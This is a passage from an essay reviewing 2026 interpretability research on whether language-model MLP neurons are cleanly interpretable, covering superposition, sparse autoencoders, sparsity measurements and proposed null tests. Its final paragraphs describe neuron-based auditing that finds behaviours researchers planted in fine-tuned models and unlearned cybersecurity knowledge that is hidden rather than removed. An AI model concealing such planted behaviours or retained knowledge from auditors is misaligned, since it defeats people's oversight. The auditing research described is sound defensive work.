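- *Predecessor.* Tigges and colleagues cite an earlier version of Arora and Wu's work and say that they build on a growing literature. Transluce's results had been public since November 2025, according to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a critical study by outsiders.
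- *Descriptions.* Arora and colleagues relied on automatic descriptions that Transluce had produced in 2024 for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Shone and Dunlap studied the same model and used the same descriptions, though they point out that the one for the "John" neuron doesn't mention John.
- *Architecture.* Llama and Qwen models both have gated MLPs. Arora's team suggests that gating may let a model store more features without becoming less sparse, and that architectures may be drifting towards sparsity in general.
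- *People.* Zhengxuan Wu, who led the AxBench study in which SAEs did badly, is joint first author of the Transluce paper. Christopher Potts commented on a draft. So at least one group already had reasons to look for something other than SAEs.
- *AI assistants.* Agents wrote the descriptions at Goodfire, and a Claude agent chose some of the neurons for Shone and Dunlap's later experiments.

Goodfire also had a commercial interest. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, in The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about a possible acquisition or partnership. That is a reason to want someone else to reproduce Goodfire's numbers, though not to dismiss them, and it doesn't bear on Arora's paper.

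Shone and Dunlap published 13 days after Tigges and colleagues and about a month after Cammarata's essay spread widely online. They may well have read both before finishing, but most of their experiments were probably under way by then. Their measure is also different enough that they couldn't have copied the result.

Unlike the other shared causes, a shared architecture limits which models the findings apply to without making them false. If neurons in gated MLPs are unusually easy to interpret, the 2023 papers could have been right about a one-layer ReLU model and the 2026 papers right about Llama and Qwen. Cammarata reports a similar effect of architecture in image models. He found that ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in model size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none.

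Arora and colleagues developed RelP concurrently with Jafari and colleagues, and used the latter team's name for it. Both teams could draw on a decade of relevance propagation and on recent work that replaces a network with a linearized copy, so the coincidence is about as surprising as the independent inventions of the electric railway. RelP's performance on a public interpretability benchmark, where it did best among the attribution methods, is better evidence that it works. Relevance propagation is also spreading to other methods. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an improved J-lens uses it to calculate gradients, an idea taken from an earlier variant called the R-lens. Groups that looked separate at the start of the year may soon use the same methods to rank neurons and read their outputs.

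This leaves about three groups, none of which simply repeated another. Their agreement should raise confidence in the broad claim more than the two SAE papers' agreement did in 2023, but a shared assumption would still limit that confidence.

One candidate is linearity, the idea that a direction in the activations means the same thing at any strength. Shone and Dunlap treat a neuron as a fixed vector whose strength depends on the context, and the J-lens reads that vector with a single linear map. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that makes a model do a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer the model toward one task but, when added together, steer it toward an unrelated third. He trained these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that ordinary neurons do, but if ordinary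 neurons did, a readout that ignores strength would miss it.

### A consensus that started from one circuit

Cammarata also discusses the agreement he wants to overturn. In 2019, he and Chris Olah were studying InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread out into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. The 2020 article *Zoom In* used the circuit to introduce superposition. According to Cammarata, it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he saw, and to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

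He now thinks they misread it. If the network stored information about cars among its dog neurons, some later neuron should read that combination back out, and he says none does. He also now thinks the famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand (2026)* reports.

If this history is right, many papers that cited superposition as the reason for polysemantic neurons were repeating one observation. The number of papers may have misled newcomers, who would reasonably assume that somebody had found more examples. It took one of the discoverers to say publicly that there had been only one example.

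But the case for superposition has always had evidence besides that circuit. *Toy Models of Superposition* produced the effect in small networks, and the 2016 work on word embeddings had found mixed meanings with different methods and data. Bricken and colleagues found neurons in their own language model that they couldn't interpret. Cammarata's account removes the example that made the idea vivid, and perhaps some of the reason for assuming superposition everywhere. So far it is one researcher's reinterpretation, and somebody outside Goodfire should check whether any later neuron extracts information about cars from the dog neurons, which is a well-defined question about a public model.

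Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses during training, each growing out of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A clever reader can find a chain between almost any two things, so Cammarata follows neurons through training and checks that each new use grows out of an old one. This is a much better test than inventing a story about the finished neuron, because arbitrary packing would produce jumps between unrelated uses.

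### Defenders and critics

In the most useful defence of superposition, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a well-trained model probably uses superposition in its residual stream but not in its neurons. Overlapping features interfere with one another, which would create too much noise if it happened everywhere. Correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The residual stream also needs compression more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons for each number. Even if each neuron had only one function, their outputs would have to overlap there.

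Linsefors also points out that a method for splitting a network's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. That method comes from Goodfire, so this last argument is not independent of the claims it supports.

On this view, the Anthropic SAE team of 2023, which worked on the MLP's neurons, may have had less to untangle than Cunningham's team, which worked mainly on the residual stream, at least in larger models. SAEs would also remain useful even if neurons are clean, because a researcher who wants to know what the model represents at some point in a text may still have to read the residual stream.

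Other critics objected to the size of the claims. Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. His objection carries some weight because he has criticised SAEs just as sharply and helped with the Transluce paper. The same article reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Cammarata could accept that figure, since labelling each neuron doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together. Arora and colleagues concede that even their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

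testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used. One reason to study a model's insides is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron that looks tidy on ordinary web text may not be tidy elsewhere. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that are known to confuse models, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a simple baseline, which is whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt.

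### Which tests exist

The best outside test so far is of sparsity. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%. A small share was enough in every family, and the share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number of neurons needed rose, because larger models have so many more.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
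|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The Goodfire result also turns out to be a little weaker than reported, though it still holds. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that is always on. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched and didn't count its neurons, which partly explains why the share they kept was only 7.8%. When inneratom-ai counted those neurons too, the share kept under Goodfire's rule rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced it to 12%.

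Another of their checks is closer to a null test. In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so it may look selective because the router has already sorted them. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of the tokens with one from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed, so the objection may not apply there.

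Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in their circuit analysis. This is a sensible control, because a random direction is a mixture of many neurons, and the case for neurons requires them to be better than arbitrary mixtures. But this comparison can't show what training contributed. Testing that would require running the whole procedure, including the agents, on a model with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did for SAEs. None of the groups lists such a test among its main results. The test matters most for the descriptions, because descriptions of SAE features from random models also scored well.

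The 90% figure needs a null test of its own. One could mix the texts that activate two unrelated neurons and ask the same raters or agents whether the mixture has one main job. If they often found one, the 90% would reflect the raters' tendency to find patterns more than the properties of Qwen3-32B. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the claim.

The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public demonstration, shows why such controls matter. It pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. These replies don't establish that the model has a smallpox neuron, because the pushes were up to 1.25 times as long as the whole residual stream at that point, and the stated method includes no comparison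 with random directions of the same length. An AI judge labelled the replies, and no human has checked the labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the computer merely batched the questions differently, although 536 of 580 clear personas came back in a rerun.

The comparison between neurons and SAE features is better supported. Arora and colleagues used public SAEs for Llama, then repeated the work on two Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope, so the result doesn't depend on one badly trained set. They tested neurons and SAE features on the same task and scored them the same way. Nobody has compared the measures of "one job" in this way. One candidate is a score for how differently a unit responds to different concepts, which Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) devised to compare SAEs with the models underneath them. A simpler step would be to apply every group's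 measure to the same few hundred neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which two of the groups have already studied. If a neuron that counts as clean on one measure usually counts as clean on the others, the three groups will have found much the same thing.

### Reproducible, faithful, useful

The neurons are reproducible, but their labels are not yet. Two people with the same model file have the same neurons, whereas two SAEs trained on that model with different seeds may share fewer than half of their features. Using neurons therefore removes one source of disagreement, though their descriptions can still vary with the text, the describing model and the threshold for a weak activation. Independent researchers have confirmed that a minority of neurons accounts for most of the effect, but the 90% and 1% figures each come from one team.

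The evidence that these explanations are faithful is fairly good for strong activations. The groups intervened on the models themselves, so their results don't depend on an imperfect reconstruction of the network. The Texas neurons behaved as expected from their labels, and Goodfire's descriptions were good enough to repair most of the damage from removing a neuron. The evidence is much thinner for weak activations. Removing them does little damage on average, but an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage on a rare task. A similar concern arose in 2022, when researchers who had designed an activation function to make neurons compete came to suspect that superposition had returned through the small activations. And although a few neurons can control an answer about state capitals, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons,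 most of which represent related concepts. So "one neuron, one job" seems a reasonable working assumption only about a neuron's largest effects.

Neurons look promising as practical tools, mainly because they need no training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, the neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained vectors. This makes neurons attractive when no labelled data is available, although prompting is still the strongest baseline for steering.

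The same study compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the researchers had planted. It also examined models that were supposed to have unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone chatting with the model could easily miss that, so this result is a better argument for looking at neurons than another steering demonstration would be. For auditing in general, neuron-based methods still have to do as well as the simple conversational tools that beat SAEs on AuditBench.
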